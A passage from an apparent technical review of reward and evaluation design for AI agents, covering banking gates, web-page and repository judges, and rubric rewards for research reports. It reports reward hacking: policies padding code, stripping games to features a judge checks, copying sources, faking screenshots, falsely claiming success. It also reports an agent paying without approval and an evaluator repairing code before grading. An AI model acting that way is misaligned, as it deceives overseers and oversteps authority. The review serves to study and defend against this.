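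Human labelers marked about 43% of the episodes as failures. GPT-4.1 mini without the policy therefore accepted about 92% of the failed episodes and 97% of the successful ones. Its Youden's index is below 0.05, so as a training reward it would barely distinguish successes from failures. The index is about 0.46 for Sol without the policy, 0.47 for the boundary evaluator and 0.64 for native scoring.

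The policy document made Sol much stricter but no more accurate. With the policy, Sol rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that people considered correct in every respect, compared with 11 without the policy. A developer who gives a judge the rules to catch violations could end up rejecting most of the good work.

Im emphasises 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden write. As judges, GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 and Sol without the policy passed 6. The boundary evaluator caught all 11, but the selection criteria guaranteed this. An episode counted only if people judged the decision to write wrong and the benchmark had not expected a write, and the evaluator detects unexpected writes. Its agreement with people across all the labelled episodes is better evidence, though it had an advantage there too, because it knew whether each task called for a write and the judges did not.

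No evaluator was good at judging whether the agent had followed the policy. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched the human labels 68.8% of the time, and no evaluator did better. The two human labellers, Im and a colleague, agreed on only 65% of episodes at first, and on 74% after they discussed the criteria and labelled the episodes again. All the judges were OpenAI models, so judges from other developers might make different errors.

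### Checking a write before it happens

The same kind of check can block a bad action instead of scoring it afterwards. Im tried this with a model that reviewed each proposed write. In the strictest version, the agent could revise a rejected write twice. If it was still rejected, the system blocked it and ended the episode. Without review, 11.1% of episodes contained a forbidden write, and none of the versions reduced that rate significantly.

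In one retail episode, the reviewer rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The system had given the reviewer only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status began at character 950. A reward that relied on this reviewer would have punished the agent because the system cut off the evidence.

### What a check on writes adds to a judge

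Im didn't test a rule that combines the judge with the boundary evaluator, but the published figures allow an estimate. Of the episodes that GPT-4.1 mini passed, 45% failed the benchmark's native scoring. If the boundary evaluator also had to accept each episode, about 30% of the rewarded episodes would still fail.

Most of the remaining errors probably involve expected writes with the wrong content. People judged the decision to write to be incorrect in 53 of the labelled episodes, and the boundary evaluator missed 29 of these. In 25 of the 29, the agent made an expected write with the wrong details or at the wrong time. ARE's exact comparison of arguments targets this kind of mistake, but it requires annotators to specify every correct action in advance.

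## Banking tasks: mandatory requirements that can set the score to zero

ARE's verifier fails a whole attempt if any required action is missing. Banking tasks can have a dozen requirements, from transferring the right amount to copying a colleague on an email, and forgetting to copy the colleague matters much less than transferring the wrong amount. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) therefore uses a checklist in which missing any mandatory item sets the score to zero, while the other items earn partial credit.

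Bank-World has 50 tasks in two simulated banks. In the 25 single-turn tasks, the agent gets one assignment and works on its own with the bank's records and tools. In the 25 multi-turn tasks, it assists a simulated manager, who supplies information, revises instructions and approves or refuses requests. Rupawalla used the benchmark to evaluate four models, not to train any.

### How the checklist becomes a reward

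For a single-turn task, the formula is

reward = G × (weight of the criteria met / total weight)

The gate G is 1 if the agent meets every mandatory requirement and 0 if it misses any. A model judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, marks the criteria. Reaching the right main decision and completing the required actions are mandatory in every single-turn task. Together these two criteria carry 50% to 60% of the weight, so an attempt scores either zero or at least 0.5.

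Programs also check the bank's records, and Rupawalla ties most of these checks to a criterion in the rubric. The criterion is met only if the check passes and the judge also accepts it. The combined checks described earlier work the same way, but they apply to the whole attempt instead of a single criterion.

In this invented example, a bank has wrongly charged a customer $200 in fees, and an agent must put this right. In attempt 1, the agent doesn't email the customer. In attempt 2, it sends the $200 to somebody else's account but reports in its closing message that the refund is complete.

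| Criterion | Weight | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund decision (mandatory) | 0.40 | Met | Met |
| Refund posted (mandatory) | 0.20 | Met | Missed |
| Calculation documented | 0.20 | Met | Met |
| Customer emailed | 0.10 | Missed | Met |
| Follow-up request opened | 0.10 | Met | Met |
| Weighted share | | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0 |

If the judge accepted the closing message as accurate, it would mark all five criteria as met, and attempt 2 would score 1. The bound check finds no deposit in the customer's account and overrides the judge's mark, which lowers the score to 0.80, and the gate then lowers it to zero.

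In multi-turn tasks, the executable checks have their own half of the score:

reward = G × (share of checks passed + weighted share of criteria met) / 2

Suppose the refund also needs the manager's approval, and the agent passes six of eight checks, which together carry 0.90 of the total weight. If both failed checks are optional, the reward is (0.75 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.825. If one of them is a mandatory check for approval, the reward is zero.

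The judge is needed even when every executable check passes. In one multi-turn task, a customer selling a truck wants to keep part of the proceeds for payroll but hasn't said how much. Rupawalla constructed an attempt in which the agent guessed the correct figure, $6,000, without asking. The attempt passed the executable checks because the balances were right, but it failed the main criterion because the agent had no instruction to move that amount.

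### How often the gates decided the score

Each model made eight attempts at each task, or 200 in each setting. The table gives the average reward, followed by the number of attempts with zero, partial and full marks:

| Model | Single-turn average | Zero / partial / full | Multi-turn average | Zero / partial / full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 95 / 28 / 77 | 0.510 | 96 / 31 / 73 |
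| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 112 / 4 / 84 | 0.538 | 91 / 21 / 88 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 121 / 11 / 68 | 0.426 | 114 / 13 / 73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 71 / 19 / 110 | 0.439 | 112 / 3 / 85 |

Of the 1,600 attempts, 658 (41%) earned full marks, 812 (51%) scored zero and 130 (8%) fell in between. Every zero involved a missed mandatory requirement, so these requirements removed all credit from 86% of the attempts that fell short of full marks. Some of these attempts would have scored badly under any rule, but in 173 of the 399 single-turn zeros, the agent made the right main decision and then failed to complete the required actions.

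Approval was a common problem in the multi-turn tasks. Rupawalla examined 255 attempts in which an agent carried out an action that needed the manager's approval. In 41 of them, the approval was missing, late or for a different amount, and all 41 scored zero. In one, Gemini had approval to release $43,650 from a reserve, found evidence that supported $51,800, and submitted a new request. It transferred the larger sum without waiting for the manager, who approved the request about three minutes later. In another attempt, Gemini waited for approval, made the same transfer and earned full marks.

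### Gates with a narrower reach

*CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits most gates to one part of a task. It is also an evaluation benchmark, with 420 browser tasks that each involve at least two websites. For each task, a language model writes a scoring program as a tree, with steps as branches and yes-or-no checks as leaves. The model also decides which items are critical. A branch scores zero if any critical item directly below it falls short. Otherwise it scores the average of its non-critical items, or 1 if it has none.

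The instructions for writing these programs recommend making the top-level steps non-critical. If an agent completes four of five such steps and misses a critical check in the fifth, the fifth scores zero and the whole task scores 0.8. In Bank-World, missing a mandatory requirement would reduce the score for the whole task to zero.

CAP's formula requires an agent to meet a branch's critical items to earn any points on that branch, but it gives no points for the critical items themselves. If a branch has three critical items and one optional item, an agent that meets only the critical items scores zero on it, the same as an agent that did nothing. Bank-World avoids this by giving mandatory items weight in the score.

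On 198 tasks, the browser agent Comet earned more partial credit than people given an hour per task (an average of 48.0% versus 35.0%) but completed fewer tasks perfectly (6.0% versus 10.0%). Xu and colleagues consider partial credit more informative, because people usually failed by overlooking one constraint in a long task. The perfect scores are also somewhat unreliable. Human graders checked 100 of the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and found four errors, all among the 17 answers the judge had passed.

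*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic zero only for cheating. The benchmark, also for evaluation only, has 114 tasks that require both desktop programs and a command line. A judge agent inspects the files, screenshots and record of actions, then scores the deliverables and, separately, eight aspects of the work, such as tool use and the authenticity of the evidence. The final score is the lower of the deliverables score and the average of the eight. If the deliverables score 0.4 and the eight aspects average 0.9, the attempt scores 0.4 rather than the average of the two, 0.65. A poor result can therefore still earn some credit, but good conduct can't raise its score.

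The judge also looks for nine kinds of shortcut, including faked screenshots and hard-coded measurements. A shortcut sets the score to zero only if the trajectory contains high-confidence evidence of it, which is sensible because a false alarm would give an honest attempt a zero. GPT-5.5's pass rate was 53.5% when only outcomes were graded and 33.3% under the full audit. This comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the shortcut check.

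### The case against hard gates

Setting the score to zero when an attempt misses a mandatory requirement hides partial progress. In one Bank-World task, agents had to work out which of a customer's receipts had supporting evidence. They got the main answer right in 30 of 32 attempts, but only one attempt received full marks and the other 31 scored zero. In the failures that Rupawalla inspected, agents had confused record identifiers, left drafts unchanged or opened follow-up requests without linking them to the customer's case. A colleague could probably correct some of these faults quickly, but the attempts scored the same as one that misjudged the receipts.

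Setting the score to zero when an attempt misses a mandatory requirement could be a serious problem in training. Four models attempted each of 50 tasks eight times, and in 42 of the 200 model-task pairs, all eight attempts scored zero. GRPO would get no training signal from such a group, even if some attempts had got much further than others. None of the benchmark projects trained a model, so this effect is inferred from GRPO's formula, not measured.

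A gate can also be too strict or wrong. In five attempts at the truck task, GPT-6.1 Sol paid the correct loan balance of $33,953.34 when the manager had approved $33,973.81. The approval was for an exact amount, so paying $20.47 less broke a mandatory rule and the attempts scored zero. At least four of the five also failed the main criterion. But if a bank meant its approvals as upper limits, the same gate would give a zero to otherwise perfect work.

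Judges' mistakes matter more on mandatory criteria, because failing one can set the whole score to zero. One Bank-World task has seven mandatory rubric criteria. If a judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, a perfect attempt would have a 13% chance of scoring zero. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded the multi-turn attempts, it agreed with Sol on 96.4% of the criteria, but Gemini's average reward rose from 0.510 to 0.571. The judges also worked from shortened records in 780 of the 800 multi-turn attempts, and nobody measured how that affected their verdicts.

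### Looking for undeserved zeros

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, searched finished runs for undeserved scores of zero. They audited five models on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, and five on 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench. They reported their findings beside the recorded scores, without changing the scores or training a model.

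A language model first sorts the gates in each grader by what they protect. Critical gates protect the work itself and anything the task explicitly requires. Process gates enforce a rule about method. Administrative gates concern packaging that the task never specified. For example, an administrative gate might fail an agent that computed the right values but saved them in `result.csv` instead of `results.csv`. If the instructions had named the file, the gate would be critical.

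The audit recommends reversing a zero only if all of these conditions hold:

- An administrative gate decided the result.
- The task had not asked for the format that the gate checks.
- The values in the output match the reference answer.
- The audit has not confirmed a false claim of success by the agent.

It reversed no zeros on either benchmark. On Agents' Last Exam, every candidate also had wrong values.

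Sediqin and colleagues separately reran the graders on the saved outputs. On Agents' Last Exam, 8 of 216 recorded failures became passes, while 36 of 102 recorded passes became failures. On Terminal-Bench, no failure became a pass and 16 passes became failures.

These results are good evidence that packaging faults rarely caused zeros on these two benchmarks, but weaker evidence about other flaws in gate design. The audit treats the benchmark's reference answers as correct, so it would uphold a gate that enforces a wrong answer. It also doesn't measure how much useful work agents did in runs that justifiably scored zero, and the team hasn't compared its gate labels with human labels.

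Undeserved passes appear to be the larger problem. The audit counts a pass as trustworthy only if the grader reproduces it, the answer can be traced to real work, the agent made no serious false claim about the result, and five runs all fall in the same score band. Only 19 of 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam and 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench met all four conditions. The other passes weren't necessarily wrong. On Terminal-Bench, 68 of the 180 failed the five-run condition, which can happen when an agent solves a task honestly but not every time.

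### What averaging would reward

The main reply to these objections is that averaging lets an agent make up for a serious failure with easy points. When Gemini transferred $51,800 without approval, it failed the approval check and three rubric criteria with a combined weight of 0.27. If it passed everything else, its reward without the gate would have been (6/7 + 0.73) / 2, or about 0.79. GRPO would reinforce that attempt in any group whose average reward was lower.

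Rupawalla calculated what an agent would score for doing nothing. The mandatory requirements guaranteed a zero in 45 of the 50 tasks. In one of the other five, the published limits imply that an idle agent would pass 80% of the applicable executable checks, presumably because many of them only confirm that it did nothing forbidden. Its actual reward would probably be low, since the judge would mark most of the rubric criteria as unmet, but a plain average would still give it credit for the checks it passed.

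Bank-World's gates also have a weakness as a training reward, because they treat unfinished work and harmful actions alike. If a payment is mandatory, an agent scores zero whether it pays without approval or stops and explains that it has no approval. An agent that can't get approval therefore scores no worse by paying anyway, and scores higher whenever the check misses the violation. Reserving the gate for critical violations, as in *Learning What to Change*, would avoid this. A banking reward could be zero for unauthorised payments and cheating, and capped at a low positive value for incomplete work.

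## Web pages and whole repositories: judges that run what the agent built

In Bank-World, a program could overrule the judge because the bank's records showed whether a payment had gone through. A request such as "build a website where club members can book a tennis court" gives a program much less to check against. It can load the finished site in a browser and press the buttons, but there is no stored answer for what should happen next or how the site should look. For tasks like this, the Qwen team runs what the agent built to collect evidence, and a model judge gives the verdict. *The Verification Horizon* describes one such judge for web pages and another for whole software projects.

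### Grading a web page from its code and screenshots

The team began with a static judge, which never operates the page. It judges the page from the source code, any browser error messages and screenshots. The screenshots show the page as it first appears, the full scrollable page and, where possible, the page with its menus and tabs open.

Each task has its own checklist. Across 671 tasks, the checklists averaged 25.9 items in six dimensions: function (37.7% of items), content (19.0%), visual quality (13.3%), layout (12.9%), user experience (9.3%) and technical matters (7.2%). The judge scores every item from 0 to 10. Under its instructions, a feature that exists but doesn't work should get no more than 5.

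Still images rarely show whether a feature works, so the instructions send the judge to the code for anything dynamic. But the code for a booking calendar can look complete even when the calendar fails as soon as a user clicks on it. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often code misleads a judge, using 502 cases that each paired a page with one feature to check. GPT-4.1, which read only the code, recognised 90.0% of the working features, but the published figures imply that it also accepted about 44% of the broken ones. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that operated the pages in a browser, accepted only about 19% of the broken features but rejected 30% of the working ones, sometimes because it couldn't complete the steps itself.

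Both were right 75.1% of the time. The browser agent's errors are probably less harmful for training, since consistent false positives do more damage than false negatives. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may make fewer errors of both kinds.

### Good rankings and poor single comparisons

The Qwen team compared its static judge with human ratings of pages built by eight models. The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a Spearman correlation (1 means identical rankings) of 0.81 when the judge was Qwen3.7-Plus and 0.905 when it was Qwen3.6-Max. The team's other ranking measure implies that Qwen3.6-Max put 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people did. But on single comparisons between two models' pages for the same task, the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time.

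Averaging can produce this combination. Suppose model A is better than model B, and the judge has a 55% chance of preferring A's page on each task. Each verdict is hardly better than a coin toss, but a leaderboard uses only the total, and over 671 independent tasks A will come out ahead more than 99% of the time.

GRPO relies on the score of each attempt. All the attempts at a prompt come from one policy, so they are likely to be more alike, and harder to rank, than pages by different models. Random scoring errors would mostly slow learning, but a consistent preference, such as one for longer code, would push the policy toward longer code. A judge with that preference can still rank models well if the better models happen to write longer code.

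The 34% to 41% agreement may look worse than it is. The team doesn't define its agreement measure or explain how it treats ties. If people often called two pages equal while the judge gave them slightly different scores, those comparisons would count as disagreements. Random guessing would agree a third of the time if there were three possible verdicts and half the time if there were two.

Li and colleagues tested judges on 654 pairs of web pages, with ties allowed. The best judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with expert preferences 70.3% of the time when it saw both pages together, compared with 84.6% for people. When it scored each page separately, as a GRPO reward normally does, its agreement fell to 60.9%.

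### Operating the page before judging it

The Qwen team's interactive judge adds a browser session to the evidence:

1. The system extracts a description of the page, including its controls, its current state and the keys it responds to. It also prepares a checklist divided into critical items and details.
2. A planner model writes the whole list of browser actions in one pass, choosing from a fixed set of operations such as clicking, scrolling, filling in a form and pressing a key.
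3. A server carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen, changes to the page and error messages.
4. A judge model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist.

For the tennis club, the plan might be to open the calendar, pick Saturday, enter a name and press "Confirm". If the button does nothing, the recording shows an unchanged page, even if the code looks convincing.

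The team chose a single pass because an agent that looked at the page after every action would cost much more, and its mistakes could accumulate. But the plan can't adapt. If an unexpected welcome message covers the calendar, the remaining clicks may miss their targets and a working site may get a poor score. Planning was also a weak point in the automated testers that Li and colleagues studied. Some plans were too general to tell two pages apart, and others were so specific that harmless differences counted as failures. In one case, both a code-reading judge and a browser agent rejected a row of rating stars because it was labeled "Presentation" instead of the required "Demonstration".

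### What the interactive judge did in training

The Qwen team trained policies with the interactive judge and with two static ones. Policies trained with the static judges learned to raise their scores by writing more and more styling and script code. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The team shows these results as training curves without giving numbers, and it doesn't explain how it computed the test scores.

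It attributes the stable length to a reward that depends on how the page behaves. That is plausible, but the interactive judge still sees the source code, so longer code could in principle raise its score. *CogEvol* (2026), which trains a model to build interactive teaching pages, shows its judges less of the code. The visual judges see only the rendered page and records from a browser that tried the controls, and the content judge reads a listing with the styling removed. By contrast, the reward in *WebUIProof* (2026) includes a small bonus for richer code, to discourage pages that look fine but do nothing, and a policy that has learned to pad its code could also collect that bonus.

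The Qwen team also used the interactive judge to pick the best of four attempts at each task, then fine-tuned the model to imitate those attempts. An intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus rose from 78 to 84 on the team's human evaluation. On QwenWebBench, an automated benchmark with chess-style Elo ratings, it rose from 1509 to 1545, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons with its earlier self. The human result is better evidence because the interactive judge appears to score QwenWebBench too. Neither result shows how much the model would have gained from imitating attempts picked at random.

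To test how stable the ratings were, the team repeated separate stages of the process five times for each of two models. The standard deviations were at most 11.4 points, so the 36-point gain is larger than the usual noise. The team also tried giving the planner the checklist so that it could choose actions relevant to the items the judge would score. This raised the average rating by about 15 points for both models, although their pages had not changed. That is a sizeable shift, since the two models were only about 40 points apart. The team counts this as an improvement, but it didn't check either set of ratings against people's, so the higher ones aren't necessarily more accurate. The experiment shows that a page's rating depends on which actions the planner chooses.

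### Games that play better and look worse

A judge that uses a browser can still be exploited. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model mainly on requests for small browser games. An agent played each game for up to eight turns, looking at the screen before choosing each action. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assessed every step and then the whole session.

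When this judge supplied the whole reward, the games worked better but looked much worse. The policy had learned to simplify the visuals and leave out features, but keep a few interactions that the judge could easily confirm. Accuracy on a benchmark of ordinary web pages rose from 48.8% to 52.2%, so that benchmark did not reveal the problem.

Wang and colleagues repaired the reward with reference pages, which GPT-5.5 wrote before training. A judge compares the best screenshot of the policy's page with the best screenshot of the reference and sets a penalty if the policy's page is clearly worse. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 100,

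reward = (interaction score − visual penalty) / 100

A drab game with an interaction score of 80 and a penalty of 30 gets 0.5, while a better-looking one with a score of 70 and no penalty gets 0.7. The penalty is zero for any page that matches or beats the reference, so further decoration doesn't increase this part of the reward.

The table shows results on 156 game requests from Cookie-Bench, which has its own automated evaluator:

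| Reward | Functionality | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1 | 81.5 | 68.8 |
| Interactive judge alone | 60.5 | 71.3 | 65.9 |
| With visual references | 58.2 | 82.3 | 70.3 |
| With references and code-level credit | 63.2 | 87.5 | 75.3 |

The references restored the games' appearance but eliminated about half of the gain in functionality. The last row also changes how training distributes the reward. For each successful action, the system records which functions in the page's code ran. Those functions then get more credit when the attempt is above average and less blame when it is below. The judge's verdicts stay the same, but training can connect them more precisely to the code responsible.

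The quality of the references also mattered. When the model's own earlier pages served as references, the overall score was almost as high, at 70.0, but several measures declined later in training. A weak reference lets the policy take more shortcuts before the penalty applies.

About a quarter of the Qwen team's checklist items cover visual quality and layout, which may protect its reward from the same problem. But the team doesn't report separate scores for appearance, so a decline like the one in the games would be hard to spot.

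### An evaluator for whole repositories

The second judge in *The Verification Horizon* grades software projects that an agent builds from a written specification. The specification describes what the project should do and how other programs will call it, but leaves the internal design open. Testing a project thoroughly could take hundreds of tests, and each new implementation can fail in ways nobody anticipated.

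Some benchmarks rely on tests. *Zero2Repo* (2026) copies the finished project into a fresh container without network access, adds hidden tests, and gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes. The Qwen team instead gives an evaluator agent the specification and the finished code. The evaluator turns the specification into a checklist, decides how to check each item, and returns both the share of items that passed and an overall score out of 10.

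The team measured the evaluator on 104 tasks from NL2Repo, a benchmark with test suites taken from the original projects. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, attempted each task, and the team kept up to four attempts with varied test results. It then calculated the evaluator's best-of-N accuracy, which is how often the evaluator gave its highest score to the attempt that did best on the tests.

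With Qwen-Plus as the evaluator, the team kept finding faults and revised the instructions each time. The original evaluator often approved plausible code without running it, or wrote only a few trivial tests. Judging by reading alone commonly causes false positives. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged formal program specifications it had written itself and accepted 49 of the 191 that concrete test cases had shown to be wrong.

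Once the evaluator ran tests, it mostly checked individual functions, so a project that crashed as soon as another program imported it could still score well. SpecBench's visible tests had a similar gap.

The evaluator also sometimes fixed bugs in the code before grading it, which hid the defects. At other times it ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or excused a failed test by arguing that the project's behaviour was an acceptable alternative. A policy trained against such an evaluator could earn credit for the evaluator's repairs, or for passing weak tests that the policy itself had supplied.

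Later, the evaluator read large parts of the code when it needed only the entry points and interfaces. This used up much of the text it could process at once and distracted it from the relevant parts. The fifth version of the instructions added long lists of forbidden commands and further rules of procedure, and made the evaluator worse on most measures:

| Version | Fault it addressed | Best-of-N accuracy | Kendall's tau | Average loss |
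|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading without running | 57.9% | 0.379 | 0.086 |
| 2 | No end-to-end test | 63.9% | 0.420 | 0.088 |
| 3 | Repairing or excusing the code | 62.4% | 0.440 | 0.081 |
| 4 | Reading too much | 67.4% | 0.473 | 0.089 |
| 5 | None (more detailed rules) | 59.6% | 0.471 | 0.098 |

Kendall's tau measures how well the evaluator ordered all the attempts at a task, with 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relation. The average loss is the difference in test score, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the best attempt and the one the evaluator chose.

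The improvement from version 1 to version 4 is about ten tasks, so the differences between neighbouring versions could easily be due to chance. The team concludes from version 5 that too many rules overwhelm the evaluator, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy fell by about eight tasks, while Kendall's tau barely changed. In a later comparison with version 4 and apparently the same model, accuracy was only 62.6%, so repeating a test may change the result by more than half the supposed effect.

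The average loss didn't improve either. Version 4 chose wrongly less often than version 1, but its wrong choices led to larger losses, about 0.27 each compared with 0.20. The team also gives too little support for using the overall score as the reward. It reports that this score follows the test results much better than the share of checklist items passed does. But in the team's figures, the checklist share had the higher correlation with the test results in versions 1 to 3, and its correlation in version 2, 0.623, was higher than the overall score's in any version.

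Technical restrictions, as well as instructions, can keep an evaluator in its role. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build web interfaces, gives its evaluator a read-only copy of the work in a separate container, so it can't repair the submission in place. The evaluator must support verdicts about behaviour with evidence from running the program, and an auditor checks that evidence. Such an auditor should catch a verdict that lacks evidence, but may not notice a feature that the evaluator didn't test.

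### Selecting training examples with the evaluator

The Qwen team also compared four models as evaluators, using version 4 of the instructions. Best-of-N accuracy ranged from 54.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 70.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. The four models differed much less as filters. A score of 8 or more was meant to show that a project was good enough, and the projects that reached it had average test scores between 0.595 and 0.615, depending on the evaluator. If these scores are shares of tests passed, the accepted projects still failed about 40% of their tests. Some of those tests may have been stricter than the specification, but that is unlikely to explain all the failures.

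A filter can still work if it rejects some good projects, but a reinforcement-learning reward has to rank all the attempts at a task. An evaluator that found real faults in every attempt and gave each one a score of 3 would be useless for ranking them.

The team tested the evaluator only as a filter. An advanced in-house model built projects from specifications that the team had derived from public repositories, and simple rules removed empty or malformed attempts. The same in-house model then evaluated the rest, and about half scored 8 or more. The team fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, on different selections and measured how well it built projects with network access switched off:

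| Training examples | Number | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.41 |
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Evaluator's selection | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All usable attempts | 19,050 | 24.75 |

Most of the gain came from imitating the in-house model rather than from the evaluator's selection of training data. That selection added 1.91 points over a random one of the same size. Training on the full set did better still, though it took 600 steps instead of 426. The 1.91-point gain is uncertain because the score varied by more than that between successive checkpoints during training on the full set, going from 23.14 to 21.15 and then to 24.75. The random selection is still a useful control, and the web-page experiment lacked one.

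### When the judge chooses what to run

A filter works on finished attempts, so the policy can't adapt to it while it operates. In reinforcement learning, the policy can learn which parts of its work the evaluator usually tries. Suppose the tennis site needs ten features and the planner nearly always tries the same seven. Leaving out the other three then rarely lowers the score, and the policy will tend to score highest by working only on the seven. The same problem occurred in the simplified games, with an agent that could take only eight turns.

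A written test suite also has gaps, but developers can read it before training and see what is missing. An evaluator decides what to test only after seeing the work, and its choices can differ between attempts at the same task. GRPO would then favor the site with the higher score even if the evaluator had only tested it with an easier set of clicks.

*WebVibe* (2026) avoids both problems by preparing the checks for each task in advance and running the same ones on every attempt. Its reward is

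reward = rendered × (0.5 × share of checks passed + 0.5 × visual score)

where "rendered" is 1 if the page is complete and displays without errors, and 0 otherwise. A judge compares the page with reference images in several states, such as before and after a click, and any state that the browser can't reach scores zero. The judge therefore grades appearance but has no say in which functions the browser tests. This suits tasks that come with reference images. An open request like the tennis club's has many good solutions, and fixed checks would either reject some of them or test very little.

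A designer could combine the approaches by running a fixed set of essential checks on every attempt and letting an evaluator explore further. The fixed checks would ensure that every grade covers the most important features, while the exploration could find faults specific to one implementation. The designer would also need to keep checking the evaluator against hidden tests during training, because its accuracy on projects by other models may not carry over to a policy that has adapted to it. The Qwen team argues that evaluators must keep improving along with the policy, as its bug-fixing monitor does when reviewers add new patterns. The team has not yet reported a training run in which the repository evaluator improves alongside the policy.

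## Research reports and writing: where little can be executed

Programs can check parts of a research report, even though a judge can't click through it to see whether it works, as it could with a tennis-booking site. Suppose an agent writes a report on whether lower speed limits make cities safer. The agent links to a city's accident statistics, quotes an official, calculates that a fall in injuries from 400 to 300 is 25%, and attaches the script that drew the report's chart.

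| Question about the report | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the link open, and does the quotation appear on the page? | A program |
| Is the fall really 25%, and does the script reproduce the chart? | A program |
| Does the cited page support the claim that the speed limit caused the fall? | A judge with the page open |
| Does the report ignore cities where injuries rose? | A judge that does its own searching |
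| Was the question worth asking? | Experts, who may disagree |

A report can pass every programmed check and still mislead. Suppose it credits a city's lower speed limits with a 25% fall in injuries, but injuries fell just as much in neighbouring cities that kept their old limits. The link, quotation and arithmetic could all be correct, but the conclusion would probably be wrong. A judge model that reads only the cited page would lack the data from the other cities needed to catch the error.

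### Scoring the citations

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write long answers. Each citation points to a snippet that the model retrieved. A program can therefore check that the snippet exists, and a judge can compare it with the claim.

A language model lists the claims in the answer. For each claim, the judge gives a support score r (1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it, 0 if they don't) and a relevance score p (1 or 0). A claim without a citation gets p = 1, and r is 0 if the judge thinks it needed a source and 1 otherwise. The two scores combine as

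f = 2rp / (r + p)

with f = 0 if both are zero. The citation reward is then

0.6 × average f + 0.4 × share of cited snippets that exist

The speed-limit report might contain these four claims:

| Claim | r | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries fell from 400 to 300 (the snippet gives both figures) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The new limit caused the fall (the snippet reports only the fall) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
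| Most residents support the limit (no citation) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deliveries took no longer (the snippet discusses deliveries but not how long they took) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average f is 0.42. All the cited snippets exist, so the reward is 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65, although two of the four claims have no support. An agent could also score 1 by making one well-supported claim and filling the rest of the report with statements too obvious to need a source. The reward therefore needs another component that measures whether the report is useful.

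Two smaller rewards encourage the agent to use the tools properly. One counts its searches and reaches its maximum at three, whatever the agent searched for. The other checks that the output contains a marked answer (0.5), a citation (0.3) and a search query (0.2).

These extras seem to matter little once the model has learned the format. Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after 650 steps of their main run. When they continued one run both with and without it, the results were similar. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from the rubrics.

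### Rubrics that change during training

Each question in DR Tulu has its own rubric. The judge gives each item a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is

sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

Items with negative weights describe faults. If a report earns marks of 1, 0.5 and 0 on three desirable items that each have weight 1, and has a fault of weight −1, it scores (1.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.17.

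Before training, a model searches for material on the question and uses it to write a permanent set of items. During training, the rubric changes at every step:

1. The policy makes several attempts at the question.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the attempts, including what the searches found, and writes new items that separate the better ones from the worse ones.
3. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every attempt on all the items.
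4. The system drops any temporary item on which every attempt got the same mark. It ranks the rest by how much the marks varied and keeps those at the top, up to a fixed number.

An item that gives every attempt the same mark doesn't affect GRPO's comparisons, but it can still be important. If every attempt misses an essential fact, the item for that fact is dropped from the temporary set, and only a permanent item can preserve it. An item that penalises a fault is also dropped once no attempt has the fault, so the fault could return and go unpenalised until GPT-4.1 detects it again.

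The new items can catch behaviour that nobody expected. Some attempts copied retrieved text word for word, which raises the citation score because a copied sentence always matches its source. GPT-4.1 can write an item that penalises this. In a small experiment on a single question asking for a survey paper, some attempts contained irrelevant Python code. The code became less common after a penalty item for it appeared. A fixed rubric had no item covering the code.

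Searching also makes rubric items more specific. When a model wrote rubrics from memory, 22% of the items stated a particular fact that the answer should contain, compared with 56% of the items based on a search and 52% of those added during training. An item that names particular benchmarks is harder to fake than one such as "discusses benchmarks", which a passing mention can satisfy.

Shao and colleagues compared fixed rubrics in short runs of 500 steps that used only scientific questions. SQAv2 is a test of scientific literature reviews that also grades citations:

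| Rubric used in training | SQAv2 | Average of three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 73.4 | 48.5 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 46.2 |
| Written from memory for each question | 83.2 | 46.3 |
| Based on a search for each question | 82.8 | 48.0 |

All the rubrics helped on the test closest to the training questions. On the other three, search-based rubrics mostly avoided a loss. In a longer comparison, letting the rubrics change during training added as much as 2 points. The full run, which used more varied questions and many more steps, improved scores on all four tests and raised their average from 53.9 to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9.

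All four tests also use rubrics and model judges, so they could miss some of the same flaws that the reward misses. The team found that the run with the highest training reward did not necessarily do best on these tests, and suspects that policies learn to produce what the training judge scores highly.

### Rewarding the evidence only when the answer is right

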